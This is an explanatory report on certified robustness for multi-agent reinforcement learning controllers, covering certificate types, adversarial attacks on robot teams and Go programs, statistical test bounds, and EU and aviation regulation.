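# Certified Robustness for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Whether Deployment Requires It and What Methods Exist

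## What is a learned multi-agent controller, and what does it mean to certify one?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several controllers learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The controllers are usually neural networks, and they may operate drones, cars, warehouse robots or traffic signals. A small change to a neural network's input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can flip its output. Certified robustness is the attempt to rule out such flips by proof. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of that work, traces the interest in proof to a long contest in which attackers kept breaking defences that had been tested but not proven.

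More is at risk with learned controllers because their outputs move machines. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to deployment in safety-critical settings, since tests alone cannot rule out rare failures. Whether deployment should require a proof depends a good deal on which of several possible properties is proved.

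### Agents, rewards and partial views

Two robots approach a crossing in a warehouse, one from the south and one from the west. At each time step, each robot chooses "go" or "wait". They collide if both go at the wrong moment, and they deliver nothing if both wait forever.

Each robot is an agent, and its policy is the function that maps what it has observed to an action. After each step, the environment returns a reward, a number that measures how well the run is going. Suppose the team earns 1 point for each robot that gets across and loses 10 points in a collision, which also ends the run. In cooperative MARL, all agents share one reward, and training adjusts the networks to raise the team's expected total reward over a run.

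Neither robot has a full view of the floor. Shelves block some of it and the sensors are noisy. The standard model for a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines by a tuple of nine items:

$$(I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma)$$

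| Symbol | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | The agents | The two robots |
| $S$ | The possible true states, with a distribution over starting states | Positions and speeds of both robots |
| $A_i$ | The actions open to agent $i$ | Go, wait |
| $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ | The probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | A robot that goes moves half a metre, or its wheels slip |
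| $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ | The reward that the whole team receives | 1 per robot across, −10 for a collision |
| $\Omega_i$ | The observations that agent $i$ can receive | Its own distance readings |
| $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ | The probability of joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ once $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$ | Sensor noise and blocked views |
| $H$ | The number of steps in a run | 20, say |
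| $\gamma$ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1, which shrinks later rewards | 1, so no discount |

Since no robot can observe the true state, memory helps. Amato defines a local policy as a map from an agent's whole history of actions and observations to its next action, and a joint policy as the set of local policies. Policies that react only to the latest observation are simpler, but they can be arbitrarily worse.

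Memory also makes the problem very large. If each robot has only two possible observations, "clear" and "occupied", and acts for five steps, it can encounter 31 different observation histories by Amato's way of counting. That allows $2^{31}$ (about two billion) deterministic policies per robot and more than $10^{18}$ for the pair. Except in toy cases, engineers don't search such a space exhaustively. They train networks that approximate a good joint policy, and a certificate has to apply to whatever policy training produced.

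Most methods train the agents together but have each one act separately once deployed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this design, centralised training with decentralised execution, the dominant paradigm in cooperative MARL. In a simulator, the training algorithm can use the true state and both robots' observations and actions. On the warehouse floor, each robot acts on its own observations, plus any messages the designers allow, without the component that had the overall view during training.

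Two such methods appear often in work on certification. Both learn action values, which are estimates of the future reward after a given action.

- Value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced, approximate the value of a joint action by a sum of one value per agent, all learned from the single team reward. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value of its own, and this choice also maximises the sum.
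- QMIX, from Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaces the sum with a mixing network that may be non-linear but must be monotonic, so that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can therefore still pick its own best action, and the combined choice is still the best one by the team's estimate.

The crossing is difficult for both. Whether the southern robot should go depends on what the western robot does at the same moment, and Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX cannot exactly represent values with this kind of dependence. Training may still produce a workable convention, such as the southern robot always yielding, but the value estimates behind it can be wrong about what happens when one robot departs from it.

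### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proved statement about a policy. To interpret it, a reader needs to know the property that stays true, the perturbation set (the changes against which it stays true), the assumptions about the environment, and the confidence level.

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) certifies teams trained with VDN and QMIX. In its basic certificate, the property is that each agent keeps its chosen action in a given state. The perturbation set contains every change to an agent's observation up to a certain size. The method uses random samples to estimate how often the policy picks each action, so the certificate holds with confidence of at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a small error probability fixed in advance. The certificate depends little on assumptions about the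 environment, because the environment doesn't change between an agent's observation and its choice of action. A claim about a whole run would need such assumptions. The certificate applies to a smoothed policy, which picks the action that comes up most often when random noise disturbs the input, so the operator has to deploy that version.

The assumptions behind a guarantee can matter more than its proof. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a high-confidence guarantee for a fixed policy on a new task, provided that the task comes from the same distribution as the tasks used to derive the guarantee. That condition may fail in the move from simulation to reality. The paper leaves this case to future work, although it is the most important one for a robot trained in a simulator.

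A perturbation set is usually a ball around the correct reading. Suppose a robot measures 4.0 metres to the crossing and 6.0 metres to the other robot, with errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and the ball has radius 0.5. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of an error is its largest component, so the condition is $\max(|\delta_1|, |\delta_2|) \le 0.5$. Each reading may be wrong by up to half a metre regardless of the error in the other, so the allowed errors form a square. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the size is the straight-line length, so the condition is $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2} \le 0.5$ and the allowed errors form a circle inside that square.

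If both readings are off by 0.4 metres, the error has $\ell_\infty$ size 0.4 and lies inside the square. Its $\ell_2$ size is about 0.57, so it lies outside the circle. The difference between the two sizes grows with the number of readings. On a laser scanner with 64 beams, an error of 0.4 metres on every beam still has $\ell_\infty$ size 0.4, but its $\ell_2$ size is 3.2. A certified radius, the largest perturbation for which the guarantee holds, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm, the number of inputs and their units. The $\ell_\infty$ ball suits a sensor with a known tolerance per reading, and Marzari and colleagues use it this way for an obstacle in front of a robot.

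Neither ball is a good model of an attacker who sends false messages. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, point out that swapping one word in a message, or shifting a signal by a few bits, can change the input by a large amount under any norm. They measure an attack by the number of messages it corrupts, and place no limit on what those messages contain.

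A certificate differs from empirical robustness, which is performance under the attacks or disturbances that somebody has tried. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as bounding the same quantity, attacks from above and verification from below. If the best known attack makes the robot change its action with an error of 0.7 metres, and a verifier proves that no error up to 0.3 metres can do so, the smallest error that changes the action lies between those two figures. More testing can lower the upper bound but cannot raise the lower one.

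A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. A certificate from a sound verifier can be trusted even if the verifier is incomplete. But when an incomplete verifier fails to prove a radius of 0.5 metres, the engineer cannot tell whether the policy violates the property or the verifier's estimates are too coarse. Many tools accept this ambiguity because complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Methods that rely on sampling also weaken soundness by a stated amount, since they may issue a false certificate with probability up to $\alpha$.

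Regulatory certification, by contrast, is the approval of a product by an authority or assessment body, and it may or may not rest on a mathematical certificate.

### Four guarantees at one crossing

**Unchanged action.** The southern robot waits when its readings are correct, and a proof shows that it also waits on every reading within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the correct one. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) writes this as $\pi(s+\delta) = \pi(s)$ for all $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the state and $\delta$ the error. This step-wise guarantee covers one decision, and the radius can differ from one step to the next. For a team, Mu and colleagues take the smallest radius among the certified agents.

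**Minimum team reward.** Whatever the sensor errors within $\varepsilon$ at every step, the two robots together score at least some figure. Wu and colleagues define the disturbed total as

$$J_\varepsilon(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t + \delta_t))$$

and look for a number that it cannot fall below. This is a closed-loop guarantee, one about the whole sequence of states, because each action helps to determine the next state and so the next reading. The same approach continues in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which bounds an exponential function of the total reward in place of the plain total.

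**Resistance to false messages.** The robots now also exchange messages about their positions. Sun and colleagues let an attacker rewrite up to $C$ of the $N-1$ messages that an agent receives at each step, where $N$ is the number of agents and $C < (N-1)/2$. With two robots, $C$ has to be 0, so the method offers no protection against false messages, because a robot that receives only one message has no others to outvote it. If two ceiling cameras also send messages, each robot receives three, of which one may be false. The robot is then guaranteed to take an action that unaltered messages would have supported.

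**No collision during the run** means that, from every permitted starting state, the robots stay more than a safe distance apart at all later times. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes this condition as $\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert > r_s$, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the positions of two robots and $r_s$ is the safe distance. Proving it requires a model of how the robots move, or at least limits on their motion.

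These guarantees do not always imply one another. A guarantee that an action stays unchanged at one moment implies nothing about the rest of the run. But if it holds for both robots in every state they can reach, and covers errors in everything the policies remember as well as in the latest reading, then sensor errors have no effect. The robots act as they would on perfect readings, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities, and the team's expected reward is the same. So this stronger guarantee also implies a minimum expected reward, the one the team would get without sensor errors. It rules out collisions only if the robots would never collide on perfect readings.

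Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every time step and still become unsafe over a long run, as errors compound. This is consistent with the previous point, because the conditions just listed tend to fail in practice. The certificate may cover only the states that the robots visited in simulation, while a slipping wheel takes them to other states. Or the action may be a continuous steering angle, and the certificate may allow it to drift by a degree at each step.

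A minimum reward rules out collisions if every run with a collision would score below it. With the points above, a floor of 0 on every run is enough. A floor on the average reward can still allow collisions. If both robots get across in 19 runs out of 20 and crash in the other, they average 1.4 points out of a possible 2, so a certified average of 1.4 is compatible with a crash in one run out of 20. Wu and colleagues derive bounds on the expected reward, on a percentile of the reward and on its absolute minimum, and only the bound on the absolute minimum applies to every run.

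Conversely, the absence of collisions guarantees only a score of at least 0. Garg and colleagues distinguish safety, meaning that something bad never happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. Two robots that wait forever are safe but deliver nothing. A guarantee about reward or collisions also doesn't imply that actions stay the same. A robot that misreads its sensor can wait one step longer without lowering the reward or causing a collision. Mu and colleagues build their reward certificate around the fact that a change in one agent's action may not change the team's reward.

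Resistance to false messages does not imply resistance to small sensor errors, or vice versa. A guarantee that covers errors of up to half a metre does not cover a message that misplaces the other robot by ten metres. If a guarantee instead allows one message in three to be corrupted, it does not cover slight noise on all three, or an error in the robot's own scanner. Sun and colleagues derive a guarantee on long-term reward as well as on the immediate action, but it holds only against corrupted messages.

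Garg and colleagues class collision avoidance between robots as a global property, meaning that it depends on the robots' joint state, whereas each robot can avoid a fixed shelf on its own. Separate proofs for two robots can therefore miss a failure that only the pair can produce. Marzari and colleagues still list it as an open question when verifying each agent separately is enough to guarantee that the team is safe.

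## How do these controllers fail, and what can testing show?

A failure can start in one agent and spread through the reactions of the others. Suppose the southern robot yielded at the warehouse crossing in every simulated training run. Dust on the southern robot's scanner then makes the western robot appear two metres farther away than it is, so the southern robot goes. The western robot's readings are correct, but it never learned to brake for a partner that keeps moving, and the two collide. Testing the western robot with a partner that yields would not reveal the problem.

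### Where failures start and how they spread

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues gave an early demonstration that falsifying one agent's observations can defeat its whole team. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small video-game battles in which each unit on one side is an agent. They first trained an attacking policy to choose the action by which one unit would hurt its team most, then searched for a small change to that unit's observation that would make it take this action. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to zero. The attack did not directly change the other units' inputs, so the team lost because of how the one unit behaved.

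Later algorithms have the same weakness. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that perturbs one unit in a five-unit QMIX team and lowers reward and win rate more than a range of earlier attacks do.

An attack can make a team less safe without lowering its reward, so an operator who watches only the reward would miss it. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attacked teams whose training also limits a safety cost, a running count of unsafe behaviour separate from the reward. Their attack jointly chooses harmful target actions for several agents, accounting for how the others will try to compensate. It then searches for small observation errors that push each attacked policy towards its target. In one simulation, six agents share control of robotic hands that turn objects. With three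 under attack, one team's safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4, while its reward stayed near its normal level (626.6 against 618.7).

Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage that such an attack can do in one step:

$$\tilde V_c(s) - V_c(s) \le 2m^2 \epsilon L_{\max} c_{\text{ind}} \left( p_{\text{unsafe}}(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right)$$

The left side is the rise in expected safety cost from state $s$. On the right, $m$ is the number of attacked agents, $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed observation error, and $L_{\max}$ is the fastest rate at which any agent's policy changes with its input. The term $c_{\text{ind}}$ caps one agent's influence on the safety cost, $p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)$ is the highest probability that any joint action leads directly to an unsafe state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The limit grows with the square of $m$ but only in proportion to $\epsilon$.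 The paper suggests that attacking more agents may therefore matter more than enlarging the errors, but an upper limit can't establish that by itself. The measured costs for the same team were 8.3, 10.7 and 21.4 with one, two and three agents under attack, whereas growth with the square of $m$ would have put the last figure near 75. The limit is also loose, because the last fraction alone equals 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

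An attacker can make a controller fail without falsifying its observations, by behaving in ways unlike anything the controller met in training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using pairs of simulated humanoids that had learned by playing against each other. They froze one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent to beat it. In a game where the victim had to run past a blocker, the new opponent learned to fall to the floor and move its limbs oddly, and the victim often fell over without any contact. Victims that could not see their opponent's position did far better against it, so the failures came from what the victims correctly observed.

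In a cooperative team, a broken or hijacked teammate can have the same effect. If a western robot has a jammed wheel and lurches in and out of the crossing, its partner sees a pattern that appeared in no simulated run. Some attacks deliberately exploit teammates' reactions. Zhu and colleagues describe one called AMI, which controls a single agent and uses its influence to draw harmful responses from the others, and another called Wolfpack, which attacks the agents that move to help the first victim.

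False messages can also make controllers fail. A false message acts like a false reading, but it can reach many agents at once. If a ceiling camera at the crossing wrongly reports both lanes clear, both robots may go. If agents compute their own messages from the ones they receive, a false message can also affect agents that never heard from the attacker. Researchers are still developing attacks that use messages, including in *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), but a certified defence exists for cases in which fewer than half of the messages are false.

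Finally, a controller can fail when the dynamics change, meaning the rules by which actions alter the world. Engineers set friction, mass and braking distance in the simulator, and the real values can differ. On a wet floor, robots can collide even when every sensor reading and message is accurate, because they slide farther than they used to after a "wait" command. Such a change can affect all agents at once, so there may be no unaffected agent to compensate.

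A broken motor changes the dynamics more drastically because it removes an action. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies this loss in poker and other games, using agents trained against copies of themselves (self-play). An adversary chose which actions to remove, and the agents that lost them did not recover even with extended training.

### How thirteen kinds of disturbance compare

Most attack papers show one way to break one kind of team, so their results are hard to compare. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests the same trained teams under thirteen kinds of disturbance, in four environments built on real robots or real data.

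| Environment | What the agents control | Tasks | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands | Two robotic hands that push, stack, throw and catch objects | 6 | About 80 |
| Quadrotor swarm | Small drones that hold or swap positions, some among obstacles | 6 | About 1,600 |
| Traffic | Signals on a 5 × 5 street grid, or cars in a convoy | 3 | About 1,000 |
| Voltage | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters on a power network | 3 | About 200 |

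They trained the teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, three algorithms that can output continuous actions such as a motor speed. Each algorithm trains an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates future reward. They varied 15 hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) one at a time, which gave 34 configurations.

Six of the thirteen disturbances act on observations. They use three methods: random noise, a gradient-based attack that changes the current action as much as possible, and a learned attack planned over the whole run. Each method is applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to one. Another six disturbances follow the same pattern for actions. For the thirteenth, which changes the environment, the researchers drew 50 variations of parameters such as obstacle size, electricity demand or the cars' maximum acceleration,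 and recorded the worst result.

Each disturbance produced two scores. Robustness is the reward while the disturbance continues. Resilience is the reward after it stops, when the team starts from whatever state the disturbance left it in. These scores and one undisturbed run make 27 evaluations. Repeating them across 18 tasks, 34 configurations and 5 random seeds gave 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 GPU hours.

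A controller can do well on one score and badly on the other. In one task, two drones fly to separate targets. With slight noise in their observations, they reached roughly the right area, but the noise kept pushing them off the exact spot. They flew normally again once it stopped. In another task, the drones coped with more and larger obstacles, though with minor collisions. Yet when they started a run close to the target, where an earlier disturbance had left them, one accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back. Li, Mao and colleagues attribute this to situations that closely resemble ones from training but require a slightly different response.

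Teams that cooperated well in undisturbed runs also tended to be robust and resilient under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew more severe. Tuning a team for ordinary performance therefore gives some protection against ordinary noise but much less against a strong attack. Robustness also depended on the algorithm, with MADDPG coping better with disturbed actions and MAPPO and HAPPO with disturbed observations.

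The most important result for certification is that robustness to one type of disturbance correlated only weakly with robustness to another, across disturbed observations, actions and environments. Robustness to weak disturbance of every agent was also a poor predictor of robustness to strong disturbance of one. A team that tolerates small errors in every agent's actions may fail when a single agent misreads its sensor. A result for one perturbation set therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

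In 9 of the 18 tasks, training settings influenced the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Some standard practices made teams worse on average, including parameter sharing, in which all agents run the same network. A higher learning rate for the critic helped. On average, the best settings for each task raised performance without disturbance by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. The same settings also improved ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness.

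These gains probably overstate the method's benefit. The researchers chose the best settings by a combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, and one of the recommended practices, early stopping, saves the version of the network with the highest combined score. The improvement therefore shows how well a team can do against disturbances that its designers already had available.

The study's environment category includes changes to the size of the reward for avoiding collisions and to the rate at which training revisits old data. Neither affects the physics that a deployed drone would meet, so the study provides less evidence about altered dynamics than about altered observations and actions.

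### Do trained-in defences hold?

An obvious remedy is to train the controllers against the attacks. Whether this works depends on what happens when the attacker can respond. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the board game Go, where programs that play far better than any human have been through several rounds of attack and defence. Go is not cooperative MARL, however, because its two players have opposed interests.

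Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could query but whose weights it could not see. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and ran the attack again. The second adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then leave the ring open to capture. Training this adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs could beat it, even though KataGo plays better than professionals.

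KataGo's strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move, measured in "visits". More visits make it harder to fool, so a win rate means little without the visit count. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and trained new adversaries against each one.

KataGo's developer had already put the first defence in place. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games began from hand-written positions with the ring pattern. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's convolutional design caused the weakness.

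In the table, the 72% figure comes from Wang and colleagues, and the 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. The other figures come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
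| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
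| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained afresh | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained afresh | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. After nine rounds, the fresh attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where the original attack had beaten the undefended network almost every time. Defenders also learned to beat any particular attacker with modest compute. But they did not learn the general rule, which human players pick up easily, that a ring of stones can be captured. Each new attacker exploited another shape of ring or, in the gift attack, a different kind of blunder, in which KataGo gives up two stones for no reason. The fresh attacker used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, and the gift attacker used 6%.

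It is uncertain how far the Go results apply to robot teams. Go favours the defender in some respects, because the attacker can make only legal moves and the victim is already superhuman. Tseng and colleagues argue that open-ended applications will therefore probably be harder to protect. But a warehouse may not face an attacker who can query its controllers millions of times, and a cooperative team is not playing a zero-sum game against an opponent. The experiments also do not rule out an effective defence, and the paper suggests training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks.

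They do give reason to doubt that a policy is robust just because it now withstands every known attack. Mu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning more generally has seen the same contest between attacks and defenses as image classification.

### What a clean test record proves

Many deployments face accidents more than attackers, and there testing can support a precise claim. Suppose a policy fails with unknown probability $p$ on each run, and engineers observe $n$ independent runs without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is

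$$(1-p)^n$$

A 95% upper bound is the largest $p$ for which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than this, fewer than 5% of test campaigns would end without a failure. Sampling methods that give formal confidence bounds build on similar reasoning.

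After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 runs. That may be good enough for a robot that sorts parcels. In a warehouse where robots meet at crossings 10,000 times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about three collisions a day.

For equipment that operates continuously, engineers count hours instead of runs. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in a billion hours, a target used for critical aircraft systems, they would need three billion hours without a failure. That would take one controller about 342,000 years, or a thousand controllers in parallel about 342 years. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The results also apply only to one fixed policy under fixed conditions. If engineers retrain the network, the old hours are no longer direct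 evidence about the new one, and the dependence on training settings that Li, Mao and colleagues found suggests that even a modest change can matter.

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to cover

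$$\frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If the aim is to estimate the death rate to within 20%, and not merely to bound it, the distance rises to 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

More frequent events require fewer test miles. Reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so just under four million injury-free miles would support the same kind of claim about injuries. Testing alone is a practical way to bound the rate of moderately rare failures, but bounding extremely rare ones also requires other evidence, such as a model of how failures arise.

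All these calculations assume that the test runs come from the same distribution of conditions as later use. An adversary breaks that assumption. Write $D(c)$ for the probability that condition $c$ arises in a test and $p(c)$ for the probability of failure under it. Testing bounds the average

$$\sum_c D(c)\,p(c)$$

while an adversary who can choose the condition gets the largest value of $p(c)$. Suppose a certain pattern of sensor errors always causes a collision but arises by chance in one run in a million. Ten thousand test runs will miss it with probability 0.99. The 3/n bound is then perfectly correct about chance failures, and an attacker who can produce the pattern still causes a collision every time.

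In the hand-control experiment by Zhu and colleagues, random observation errors on three agents left the team's safety cost at zero, while deliberately chosen errors within the same size limit raised it to 21.4. This gap between random and adversarial disturbances may widen as tasks grow. Within one family of poker games, *When Actions Disappear* reports that the adversary's advantage over random removal of actions rose from 2.2 times in a version with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531.

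If engineers include an attack in the test programme, the 3/n bound applies to that attack but not to new ones. After nine rounds of training, the defended Go program lost a few percent of its games against the earlier attackers, and a long series of those games would have given a tight and accurate bound on that loss rate. A newly trained attacker then won 81% of its games against the program at 512 visits.

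## What do regulators, standards and existing deployments demand?

None of the laws and standards in the table below requires a mathematical robustness certificate for a learned controller, whether it acts alone or in a team. Most require evidence in proportion to the risk and let developers choose what kind. A few mention formal methods, which prove properties of software or neural networks, but none requires them.

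| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Evidence | Place of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law, not yet applicable | An "appropriate level" of robustness, no method named | Not mentioned |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (aviation) | Non-binding guidance | Test cases, including adversarial ones | An option |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (aviation) | Draft standard | Evidence of a controlled development process | None in the committee's 2025 outline |
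| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (neural networks) | Voluntary standard | Formal analysis of a network | Explains how to do it |
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Voluntary standard | Analysis, simulation, track and road tests | An option |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Voluntary standard | A structured safety argument | An option |

### The EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This would include errors caused by a teammate that behaves strangely.

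Article 15 leaves open how a developer should achieve this. It allows redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a team of robots with a reliable emergency stop might comply without any proof about its neural networks. The article does not specify any of the four parts of a certificate (property, perturbation set, assumptions and confidence), but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

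A separate paragraph of the article, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. It requires measures against "adversarial examples", inputs designed to make a model err, but only "where appropriate". Machine-learning researchers would also call resistance to such inputs robustness, so a developer who reads only the robustness paragraph could miss the cybersecurity requirement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both sets of provisions.

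Whether the duty applies to a given controller depends on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Point 2, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic or the supply of electricity, among other infrastructure. The learned traffic signals and voltage controllers that Li, Mao and colleagues tested operate in these sectors, but they count as high-risk under this point only if they are safety components.

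*Recital 55* of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a narrow gateway, under which a system must meet several conditions at once.

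On this reading, a policy that times traffic lights to shorten queues might fall outside Article 15, because its purpose is efficiency and the junction cannot work without it. A separate component that prevents conflicting green lights would much more clearly be covered. However, the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, which supports covering the timing policy too. The final guidelines may settle which reading applies.

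The duty also does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which lists products that EU safety law already covers. The EU moved both dates in its 2026 Omnibus, an amending law. The duty for Annex III uses was originally due to begin in August 2026.

The Act affects aircraft and road vehicles indirectly, because the bodies that write the rules for each sector must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Aviation has done the most detailed work on what that means for a neural network.

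### Aviation

In conventional aircraft software, an inspector must be able to trace each line of code to a written requirement. Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Neither practice transfers well to neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to comply with any new rules.

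Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Concept Paper, published in March 2024, sets objectives and pairs each with an "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of evidence the agency expects to accept. Three of these objectives are relevant to certified robustness.

- **LM-12** concerns stability under ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise. Applicants should verify it across the whole range of conditions in which the system is meant to operate, including edge cases.
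- **LM-13** concerns robustness in adverse conditions. Applicants should support it with test cases, including inputs from outside the intended operating conditions and "adversarial" cases that might upset the network.
- **IMP-06** concerns the conversion of a trained network into the software or hardware that will run on board. Applicants should verify that the conversion has not damaged the network's properties.

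Under LM-13, EASA calls formal methods a promising means of compliance but notes that they appear to be limited to local evaluations. A local evaluation covers only the inputs close to a given one, so it corresponds to a step-wise guarantee and would leave the rest of a drone's flight unproved. EASA also suggests using solvers to find inputs that make a network fail, then retraining the network on them. The Go experiments give a reason for caution about this advice, because new attackers beat the retrained programs.

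The strongest wording about proof is under IMP-06, where EASA expects specific verification methods, such as formal methods, to be necessary. But this proof would show only that the installed network behaves like the trained one. If the trained network brakes too late when a reading is slightly wrong, a perfectly converted network will too. The accompanying text also allows a developer to run the same test data through both versions and compare the results.

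In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a real product, a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. They reported that formal methods could help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the Concept Paper's objectives. Maintenance crews use this network's output on the ground, so an error does not feed back into the next input as it would in a flight controller.

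None of this yet gives developers a way to get a MARL controller approved. Aviation equipment is graded by how much harm its failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for failures with no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only at levels C to E, and only if it uses offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers and stops learning before it enters service. This excludes reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards instead of known answers.

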